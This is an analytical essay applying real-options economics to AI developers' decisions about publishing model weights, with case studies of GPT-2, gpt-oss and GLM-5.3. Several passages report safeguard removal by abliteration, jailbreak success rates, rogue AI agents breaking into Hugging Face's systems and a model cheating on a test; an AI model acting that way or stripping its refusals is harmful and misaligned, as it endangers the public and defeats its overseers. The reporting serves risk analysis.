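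Even if waiting is justified now, it may not be justified later. With a loss of 100 and a benefit of 10 per period, the expected loss equals the benefit when the probability of the bad state is 0.1. If early tests lower that probability from 0.3 to below 0.1, the benefit lost by testing for another six months will exceed the expected loss it could prevent.

G does matter in two situations. One is when a late release is worth less than a prompt one, for instance because would-be users have built their systems around something else. If the delay cut the good outcome from 60 to 30, waiting would yield 21, slightly less than publishing now. Impatience can also make waiting the worse choice. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays 4 or nothing with equal probability. Investing now has an expected gain of 1, and waiting to learn the payoff has an expected gain of 1.5 one period later.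 Waiting is therefore better only if the investor values next period's gains at more than two-thirds of the same gains today.

The other situation arises when the realistic alternative to waiting is never publishing. In the fifth row of the table, the two states are equally likely and publishing now has an expected value of -10, so a cautious developer who didn't consider learning more would shelve the model. Waiting is worth 30 more than shelving it, entirely because the developer might learn that the good state holds. Option value can therefore be an argument against permanent secrecy as well as against immediate release, though people who want to keep weights private have less reason to make the first argument.

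### When expecting to learn more favours acting sooner

Fisher and Hanemann's proof that the prospect of information favours preservation assumes that the planner must develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need modification when the planner can choose any amount in between. AI developers have such intermediate choices, since they can give the weights to fifty researchers or five thousand, or publish a smaller version of the model.

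Larry Epstein analysed the general problem in 1980, asking how the prospect of better information changes the size of the irreversible commitment a person should make today. His theorem treats the extra value of committing slightly more today as a function of the beliefs the person will hold later. Better information reduces the commitment if that function is concave (bends downwards) and increases it if the function is convex (bends upwards). If the function is neither, the theorem gives no general answer.

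Information can be useful to people who have already acted as well as to those who have waited. Arrow and Fisher's planner has nothing left to decide once the land is gone, so later information is worthless to them. Publishing weights ends the developer's control over them, but other people still have plenty to decide.

Suppose publishing a model's weights brings a benefit of 5 in period 1 and 15 in period 2. In period 2, criminals will use the model for one of two equally likely kinds of attack. Hospitals and banks can prepare for only one kind. If they prepare for the right one there is no damage, and if they prepare for the wrong one the damage is 60. If nobody will find out in time which attack is coming, publishing has an expected value of 20 - 30 = -10, and the developer should keep the weights private. If researchers will find out before period 2, the defenders will prepare correctly,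 so publishing now is worth 20 and waiting until period 2 is worth only 15. Here, expecting better information is a reason to publish immediately.

How often real releases resemble this case depends on whether defenders can act on what they learn. They can often repair software flaws, but they mostly can't counter a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, at least not quickly, so the original model with its bias towards waiting is a better guide for pathogens.

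Fisher and Hanemann also assumed that the planner learns equally fast whether or not the land is developed. They had in mind a wild plant whose medicinal value researchers would discover by studying it, not by ploughing up its habitat. The assumption fits safety tests that a developer can run in private, but it fits less well when the question is how the public will use a model, since publishing the weights is one way to find out. What the developer learns from publishing comes too late to change its decision about those weights, but it can improve the decision about the next model.

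### The idea outside economics

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel 2017) applies the idea to the strategy of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Its examples include allying the movement with a political party and letting it grow very large, both of which are easier to do than to reverse.

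Schubert and Garfinkel treat reversibility as a matter of degree. They define it as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, so a decision that nobody can undo has an infinite cost of return and a reversibility of zero. By this measure, publishing weights scores close to zero and withholding them scores very high, because the developer can easily upload the files later. The definition leaves out the benefits that people lose while the weights are private, so a high reversibility score doesn't show that those losses are small.

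They add that reversibility has no value to people who are already certain how good each strategy is or who cannot learn more. This restates premise 3 of the argument for waiting. Even when reversibility has value, a large enough difference in the strategies' expected value can outweigh it, as in the third row of the table.

Ryan Carey, a reader, objected that the essay's title is close to a tautology. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Garfinkel is listed as a co-author of the essay, a curator who later recommended it repeated the objection but called the idea "true and useful". Carey has a point. If option value is the value of having a choice, then a decision that removes the choice removes its option value by definition. The amount of value lost isn't obvious, though, and in the example it ranges from 0 to 30 depending on the figures.

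Schubert and Garfinkel point out something that the two-period models leave out. If a group repeatedly has the chance to take an irreversible step, and the probability that it does so each time stays above some minimum greater than zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. Suppose that each month there is a 2 per cent chance that a company's withheld weights become public, through a leak, a change of management or a change of mind. After five years the chance that they are still private is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30 per cent. A developer that intends to withhold weights for years therefore has to keep reducing the monthly chance of release. The risk is much smaller for a developer that plans to publish within a year.

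### Models of AI releases

Some economists have recently applied real options to AI, though not to the question of whether to publish weights. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, tries to explain why AI companies go quiet for long periods, release a run of small updates, and occasionally replace a product's underlying model. The firm in his model can make a cheap change that is easy to reverse (a patch) or an expensive one that is harder to reverse (a pivot). It can also choose how often the public receives information about its performance and safety. He shows that the firm does best to pause this information briefly just before certain decisions, and he predicts a dip in technical disclosures before major releases.

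That prediction matters when judging a developer's claim to be waiting for test results. In Buhai's model, a company can profit by staying silent before a release to manage its reputation, so silence alone is no evidence that it is testing anything. His irreversible step differs from publishing weights, however, because it is a change of product, and the firm can pay to change the product again. The model also counts only the firm's payoffs, not those of people its products might harm.

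Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business customer's choice between fully deploying an AI system, running a limited pilot, and waiting for better technology. Tewari proves that greater uncertainty about future technology raises the value of waiting and of running a pilot but doesn't change the value of full deployment, so long as the average forecast stays the same and deployment pays off in proportion to progress.

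The release example behaves the same way. Suppose the good outcome is 90 instead of 60 and the bad outcome is -170 instead of -100. The average for period 2 is still 12, so publishing now is still worth 22. The value of waiting and learning rises from 42 to 63. The bad news principle explains this gain of 21, because the expected loss that waiting avoids has risen from 30 to 51.

Like Tewari's pilot, giving weights to a few researchers or offering hosted access first costs something, yields knowledge, and leaves the larger commitment for later. In his model, though, a business that abandons a pilot loses only what it spent, while a developer that shares weights with researchers can lose much more if one of them leaks the files. Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason for a customer to wait for better systems. For a developer holding weights, faster progress means that someone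 else will publish a substitute sooner.

He also cites Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argued in 2004 that not every sequence of decisions is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A developer that would never publish, whatever the tests showed, fails the last condition, so it cannot claim the 20 in the example as a benefit of its caution.

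Neither Buhai nor Tewari separates the value of waiting to a company from its value to everyone else, and the difference can change whether waiting is the better choice. In the third row of the table, where the benefit during the wait is 35, society as a whole is worse off by 5 if the developer waits. But a company that earned an extra 10 from selling hosted access during those six months, because nobody could download the model and run it themselves, would still have a good commercial reason to wait.

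## What can be learned while weights are held back

In the worked example, waiting was worth 42 and publishing at once was worth 22. The value of 42 is based on the assumption that six months of tests would certainly show whether the model was benign. Premise 3 is only that people could learn something in time, so the example needs a probability that the tests would give that answer.

Let L be the chance that decisive information arrives before the developer publishes. (The earlier algebra used the same letter for the loss in the bad state, which from here on is simply 100.) If the information arrives, the developer publishes only a benign model and expects 42. If it doesn't, the developer publishes after six months anyway, on the evidence it had at the start, and expects 12. So

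waiting = 42L + 12(1 - L) = 12 + 30L

and waiting beats publishing at once only if L is greater than 1/3. The 30 is the quasi-option value from the original example. If nobody can learn anything, L is 0 and no quasi-option value remains.

### How high L has to be

The threshold of 1/3 is the forgone benefit, 10, divided by the expected loss, 30. If the chance of the bad state is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the expected loss falls to 20 and L has to exceed 1/2 for waiting to be worthwhile. At 0.05 the expected loss is 5, and even certain information isn't worth the wait. This rule applies to a developer that would publish if it learned nothing. When the two states are equally likely, a developer that learned nothing would shelve the model, and any chance of learning makes waiting better than both publishing and shelving.

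A much smaller chance of exposing a dangerous model can justify a short delay. Two weeks is a thirteenth of six months, so if the benefit of release builds up evenly, a two-week delay forgoes a benefit of about 0.8. A 3 per cent chance that those two weeks expose a dangerous model is then enough to justify the delay. However, L is zero if the developer will publish whatever the tests show, no matter how good the tests are.

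Few tests are decisive. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of benign ones, and the developer publishes only if the test flags nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.63 × 60 - 0.06 × 100 = 31.8, about the same as a perfect test that arrives in time two times out of three. A test that flags 30 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of benign ones raises the value of waiting only from 12 to 12.6. Delaying a model to run the second test would be a mistake, even though the developer could truthfully say that the delay was for safety testing.

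Delay can also be worthwhile when nobody learns anything about the model. Suppose hospitals and banks spend the six months repairing their systems, so that the loss in the bad state falls from 100 to 60. With L at zero, waiting is then worth 0.7 × 60 - 0.3 × 60 = 24, slightly more than publishing at once. This gain comes from preparation, so it should not be counted as quasi-option value. If information might arrive as well, waiting is worth 24 + 18L. Information adds less than before because there is less damage left to avoid.

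The two reasons also call for different kinds of delay. People who are preparing want a release date they can plan around. Information is useful only if the developer can move the date or cancel the release.

### Tests, hosted use and release

A developer that withholds weights can learn from its own tests and from how people use the hosted model. It can learn other things only after outsiders have the weights.

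While the weights are held back, the developer can test what the model can do when skilled people try hard, because it can run any experiment that an attacker might run later. It can fine-tune the model on dangerous material, strip out its refusals, connect it to search and hacking tools, or hand it to outside specialists under contract. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published the month before. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by *abliteration*, which usually means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppressing it. The altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic needed public weights to do this to another company's model, but Z.ai could have done it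 privately before the release. Before publishing a model, a developer could learn much of what outsiders discover about it afterward.

Tests are less useful for predicting harm. In CyberGym, a popular test of hacking ability, a model is given the description of a known flaw and the code that contains it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) points out that a high score doesn't show that the model can find unknown flaws or break into a real system without being told where to look. The score also doesn't show how many people would try to use the model for such attacks.

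Hosted use fills part of that gap. A developer can see what people ask for, which tricks get past the safeguards, and which uses customers will pay for. But careful criminals avoid a service that keeps records, and hosted users can't remove the safeguards from their own copy, so the developer learns little from them about modified versions. Rare misuse is also hard to rule out. If 100,000 people use a hosted model and none of them misuses it in a particular way, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such users would. That rate still allows up to about 300 misusers among ten million people, and it assumes that people who download the weights resemble those who pay for an account.

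A developer can guess what thousands of strangers will do with a model they control, but can measure it only after release. In July 2026 rogue OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company then investigated with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous open-weight model, because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests. Nobody would have thought to test for that use before release. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian company's review of the next release, found that within about a week people had compressed the new model into several formats for smaller machines and had downloaded its smaller sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, almost five times as often as GLM-5.3 itself.

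Hugging Face publicly described how it had used GLM-5.2. Criminals don't disclose how they use a model, and the developer can't see what they do on their own hardware. People therefore get evidence of a release's benefits sooner than evidence of its harms, which they may learn of only from the damage.

### Learning through adoption

The models of waiting in the previous section assume that news arrives while the investor does nothing. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman instead examined an investor who learns only by spending. Suppose a possible drug has a 1 in 4 chance of working and would then be worth 100. The first stage of research costs 10 and shows whether the drug works, and the second costs 40. A company that had to commit to both stages would expect to lose 25. A company that can stop after the first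 expects to gain 0.25 × (100 - 40) - 10 = 5. A project can therefore be worth starting even if committing to all of it at the outset would lose money on average.

Roberts and Weitzman's reasoning can be used to argue for early release, since people should start using a model if only use reveals what it will do, but it fits hosted access much better. The gain of 5 depends on being able to stop. A developer can end hosted access and lose little more than it has spent, but one that publishes weights to find out whether they are dangerous has already committed to the second stage.

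Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar ideas to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and industries that have already adopted it may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to spread the technology slowly at first and then faster. They also find, counterintuitively, that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, because a disaster would do more damage if the technology were already in use.

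In the release example, suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 0.3, and that if it is, any six months of use would reveal the danger with probability 0.5. After six months with no sign of danger, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 0.18, and after a year it is just under 0.10. Below 0.10, waiting another six months loses more than it can save.

Months without an incident are evidence that a model is safe only if any danger could have appeared in that time, and a model that nobody uses will cause no incidents whether it is dangerous or not. Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model omits this condition because it assumes that people learn simply as time passes. Their planner can also let industries adopt the technology one at a time, starting with the safest. A developer can do that with hosted access, for example by opening a model to hospitals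 first, but it can't restrict published weights to hospitals.

Joshua Gans showed in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delaying AI depends heavily on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly from real-world use, that generally favours faster adoption, because the harms surface sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it. His argument therefore supports opening a hosted model widely and early, but gives weaker support for publishing the weights.

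The case for learning by releasing a model becomes stronger when a developer has several models to decide about. Suppose a second model is coming with the same payoffs as the first, and whatever is true of the first is true of the second. If the first is public, the developer will know whether to publish the second by the time it is ready, and will expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 from it. Without that knowledge, it would expect 22 from publishing the second model at once, or 42 from waiting for a perfect test. What the developer learns from the first release is therefore worth 27 if no private test could provide the same information, but only 7 if a perfect test is available.

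Real models differ from their predecessors, usually by being more capable, so a past release teaches less about the next one. For example, the fact that nobody did much damage with GPT-2 is poor evidence about the risks of GLM-5.3. A developer can also learn from a competitor's release without taking any risk of its own, which gives it a private reason to let someone else go first.

Developers have publicly cited safety as the reason for at least three release delays, one each in 2019, 2025 and 2026. A delay was a real option only if some finding could have led the developer not to release the weights. To judge this, outsiders can check whether the developer set the release date before finishing its tests, and whether it named a result that would have stopped the release.

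### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but at first released only a small version because it worried about fake news, spam and phishing. It published a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI used the time to gather all the kinds of evidence described above except hosted use. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how convincing the model's news articles were. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output,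 which it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Because the smaller versions were already public, OpenAI could also look for misuse of them, and it reported no strong evidence of any.

Publishing the smaller models first was a clever way to get evidence that only release can provide while the main decision was still open. It also narrowed that decision, because by November OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model whose text was only slightly more credible than that of the next largest, which was already public. In the Cornell researchers' later survey, readers gave the two models' text credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

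By then OpenAI had also lost much of its control over whether a model like this was public. In June a student in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had built a copy of the full model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and his copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a better copy on 22 August, 189 days after the announcement. Training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. So for the last 75 days that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could download a similar one.

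In February OpenAI had a real option to stop at any size, because it had promised no date for the largest model. But it never said how much misuse would make it stop, which weakened the option. By the autumn little of that option was left, as OpenAI more or less acknowledged in November. It said that others had released larger models since August, and that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The evidence supported publishing, but it is hard to see what evidence could have reversed the decision after 22 August.

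### gpt-oss, July and August 2025

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in June 2025 because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, Sam Altman postponed it again for safety tests and said he didn't know how long they would take. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss 25 days later, on 5 August.

In the main experiment of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI played the part of a well-funded attacker. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to making biological threats while it could browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They then compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other companies.

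Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of its safety policy for both biology and hacking. In biology, a High model could give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

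A bad result would probably have affected the decision to release. On 17 July, six days after Altman's postponement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, and treated it as High in biology, which meant protecting it with monitors and filters. OpenAI couldn't have run those protections on other people's computers. If the malicious training had taken gpt-oss to the same level, OpenAI would have had to break its own policy to publish the weights. The company had also consulted outside experts about the method and adopted many of their recommendations.

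The open-weight models available for comparison changed while OpenAI waited. One of them, Kimi K2, came out on the day Altman announced the delay. A developer that judges its model against the best available substitute can therefore find that waiting makes its model look safer, although the model hasn't changed. This is a legitimate finding, since the marginal risk of the release really does fall, but it means that part of what OpenAI learned in those weeks came from its competitors' decisions.

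Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain how it would have acted on a failed test. It judged its own results, and the experiment gives only a lower bound on what later users could train the model to do. Still, of the three delays, this one is closest to what the theory describes. The end date was open, the test matched the danger, and OpenAI wrote down the threshold before running the test.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

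Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave paying customers hosted access immediately but held back the weights because the model had become so good at hacking. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds before.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without a new base model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but that its skill at exploiting them grew more than intended. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows a rise from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic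 offers only to vetted organisations, scored 78.0 on ExploitBench.

Z.ai planned to use the two weeks to let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings while it strengthened the safeguards. It had already tested its systems on real software with Chinese security teams, and My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that these tests found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

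The weights appeared on schedule or slightly early. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates their release to 28 August, and noze dates it to 25 August. Z.ai published very little about what its partners had found. The model card contains the scores the company had released on 14 August, with notes on how it obtained them, but no results from the safety evaluation. The only visible change in terms was that GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, whereas the GLM-5.3 licence requires companies with revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. This requirement affects a few very large cloud providers but does not stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server.

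Independent evidence came later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published a report on 29 September. Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), quotes CAISI's verdict that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

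Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells hosted access, so it gains if people worry about open weights, but its figures are specific. It reported that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier, did so in 56. In July, British and American government testers had run the same benchmark on Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open-weight models, and it had never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, but Anthropic's results made that reading out of date within weeks.

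Fasano and colleagues also say that the model's abilities can help defenders. Their finding about safeguards is more damaging for Z.ai, because strengthening them was half the stated purpose of the delay. Anthropic found that people had published versions with weakened safeguards within days of the release, according to ASCII.jp's *「誰でも入手できるAI」がサイバー攻撃を自律構築 Anthropicが「GLM-5.3」に警鐘*. Z.ai had acknowledged on 14 August that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Better refusals may still stop casual users, but Z.ai knew they would not stop determined ones, and it would have learned how quickly they would fail by running its own abliteration test.

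Neither of Z.ai's quoted statements about the two-week wait mentions a result that would have stopped the release. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as announcing that the weights "will be publicly available soon in two weeks", and the passage of the announcement that traeai reproduces calls this "a staged approach to release". Diario TI, however, understood the date as conditional on a satisfactory review. The release of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash further undermines the idea that Z.ai might have withheld the larger model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had already published Flash's weights under the MIT licence while the larger model's were still due. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and Flash combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's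 prices.

The timetable was also too short for independent evaluators to inform the decision. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after that model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 34 days after hosted access began. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an outside test by the security company Irregular, which came out on 30 October. Early access to the weights would probably have sped up these evaluations, but Z.ai would still have needed to leave the release date open.

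The delay therefore looks like a scheduled postponement, with L at or near zero. It may have been worthwhile as preparation. Z.ai's partners had a strong hacking model two weeks before attackers could run it unsupervised, and the company was reporting flaws to the affected projects. But only 53 of its findings were public on 14 August, and thousands were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to repair one before it publishes the details. Unless the projects worked unusually fast, many of those flaws were still unrepaired when anyone could download a model capable of finding them again.

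## How long a withheld capability stays out of public hands

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still gathering evidence about GPT-2, two students published a similar model. After that, no finding could have kept the capability from the public. Premise 4 of the argument for waiting is that nobody else will release a comparable model before the information arrives, so the developer's choice will still make a difference.

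### Adding a rival to the example

Let r be the probability that someone else publishes a substitute before the developer decides. If that happens, the public gets the model's benefits and harms whatever the developer does, and the expected payoff is 12, as if nobody had learned anything. If it doesn't happen, waiting is worth 12 + 30L as before. Together,

waiting = 12r + (12 + 30L)(1 - r) = 12 + 30L(1 - r)

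Publishing at once is still worth 22, so waiting is better only if L(1 - r) exceeds 1/3. If the tests are certain to give an answer (L = 1), the developer should wait when r is below 2/3. If they give an answer only two times in three (L = 2/3), r has to be below 1/2.

The formula assumes that the substitute brings the same benefits and harms as the developer's own model. If the substitute is weaker, the developer's decision still matters. If it could do only half the damage, r would count for half as much. With an r of 0.5 and tests that give certain results, waiting would then be worth 34.5 instead of 27.

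Using L(1 - r) as the chance of learning in time also assumes that learning and replication are independent. If L is 0.6 and r is 0.4, that chance is 0.36 and waiting is worth 22.8, barely more than publishing. But a developer might learn what its own model can do from a research paper on making models better at hacking, and competitors might learn from the same paper how to build a similar model. If learning and replication tend to happen together in this way, the chance of learning in time could be as low as 0.2, and waiting would be worth only 18. If the developer learns mostly when no rival is close, the chance could be as high as 0.6, and waiting would be worth 30.

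The formula understates the value of waiting when a substitute appears in the first month, because it deducts the whole forgone benefit of 10 even though people start using the substitute instead. It can also overstate the value of waiting, because it counts the entire loss of 100 as avoided when a developer learns its model is dangerous and keeps it private. Somebody might publish a substitute a month after that decision, in which case the developer has only postponed the loss.

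### How quickly exclusivity fades

A longer delay gives rivals more time to replicate the capability, so r increases. The simplest assumption is that replication is equally likely in every month until it happens. If the mean lag is M months, the chance that nobody has replicated the capability after t months is e^(-t/M). The first two columns of figures below use this rule, and the other two show different patterns with the same mean of four months.

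| Months since the capability appeared | Constant chance, mean 4 months | Constant chance, mean 7 months | Fixed lag of 4 months | Nothing for 2 months, then a constant chance with mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 65% | 100% | 61% |
| 6 | 22% | 42% | 0% | 14% |
| 12 | 5% | 18% | 0% | 1% |

If the chance of a substitute appearing is constant over time and one arrives after four months on average, waiting six months for a perfect test is worth 12 + 30 × 0.22, or 18.7, which is less than publishing at once. If the average is seven months, waiting is worth 24.7. Waiting and publishing are worth the same at an average of about five and a half months. The values are close enough that how the forgone benefit is counted can change which choice is better. If a substitute serves honest users as well as the original would have, the six-month wait is worth 23.5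 even with an average of four months, slightly more than publishing.

Faster testing helps more when rivals are close. Shortening a perfect test from six months to three raises the value of waiting from 42 to 47 if there are no rivals, and from 18.7 to 31.2 if rivals lag by four months on average.

If the lag is fixed, the option keeps its full value until the lag ends, then loses it all at once. A developer that knew the lag was exactly four months could run a three-month test without any risk of being overtaken, and would have no reason to start a five-month one. Real lags probably fall between these patterns. A competitor needs time to train a model, so it is unlikely to replicate the capability in the first few weeks unless it was already close to doing so. After that, the date depends on luck, money and other companies' release plans. The last column of the table roughly approximates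 this intermediate pattern.

A capability may also have appeared elsewhere before the developer began withholding it. If the developer's model matches what another company's closed model could do four months ago, four months of the lag have already passed.

### The race between learning and replication

The calculations so far assume a fixed date for the decision. A developer could instead wait until it learns the answer or somebody publishes a substitute, whichever comes first. Suppose learning happens at a constant rate of m per month and replication at a constant rate of k per month. In any short interval, the chance of learning is proportional to m and the chance that either event happens is proportional to m + k, so the probability that learning comes first is m/(m + k).

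If a developer needs three months on average to learn what it wants to know, it has a 57 per cent chance of finishing before others replicate the capability when replication takes four months on average, and a 70 per cent chance when replication takes seven. If the developer needs six months on average, those chances fall to 40 and 54 per cent.

The race also ends sooner when rivals are fast. If learning takes three months on average and replication takes four, the developer expects to wait only 1.7 months for one or the other. If the substitute is as useful to honest people as the original, they lose 2.9 units of benefit during the wait, against an expected gain of 17.1 from learning first. If replication took one month on average, the gain would fall to 7.5 and the loss to 1.25. Because both shrink in the same proportion, a fast rival makes this kind of wait less valuable but still worthwhile.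 However, that result depends heavily on the generous assumption about later substitutes, because a rival that needs a month to catch up before the decision will probably need no longer after it.

### Measured lags

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. AISI uses its own hacking tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch's index. The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares models on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

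All of them look for a closed model that the open-weight model roughly matches and count the time between the two. CAISI names the matching closed models, and the table gives the time between their release and GLM-5.2's.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
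| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| AISI | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
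| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as a match. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is lenient. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six. The average gap in that period was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since September 2024.

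The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in between. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point. It is also the shortest wait for any ability the release makes public. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, but it was also the first open-weight model to reach some lower scores that closed models had passed earlier, so the wait for those was longer.

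In Raschka's figures, Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier on 1 December. Ergo scored 323, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been public for 27 days. By this measure, Amazon had no exclusive capability left to withhold. For a company behind the frontier, the relevant lag is the time until the next open-weight competitor, which can be much shorter than the time since the first closed model.

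AISI's lower figure of four months comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

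AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the unusually large jump made in April by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3, an open model whose weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, nearly matched it on ExploitBench. Barry finds a longer lag for GLM-5.3 across several benchmarks.

### Public and private benchmarks

Most of these lags are probably underestimates. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. It also notes that leading closed labs sometimes don't release their best models at all.

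CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. PortBench may also be better at separating strong models, so over-familiarity with public tests may not explain all of the larger gap. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implies a lag of at most two months, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

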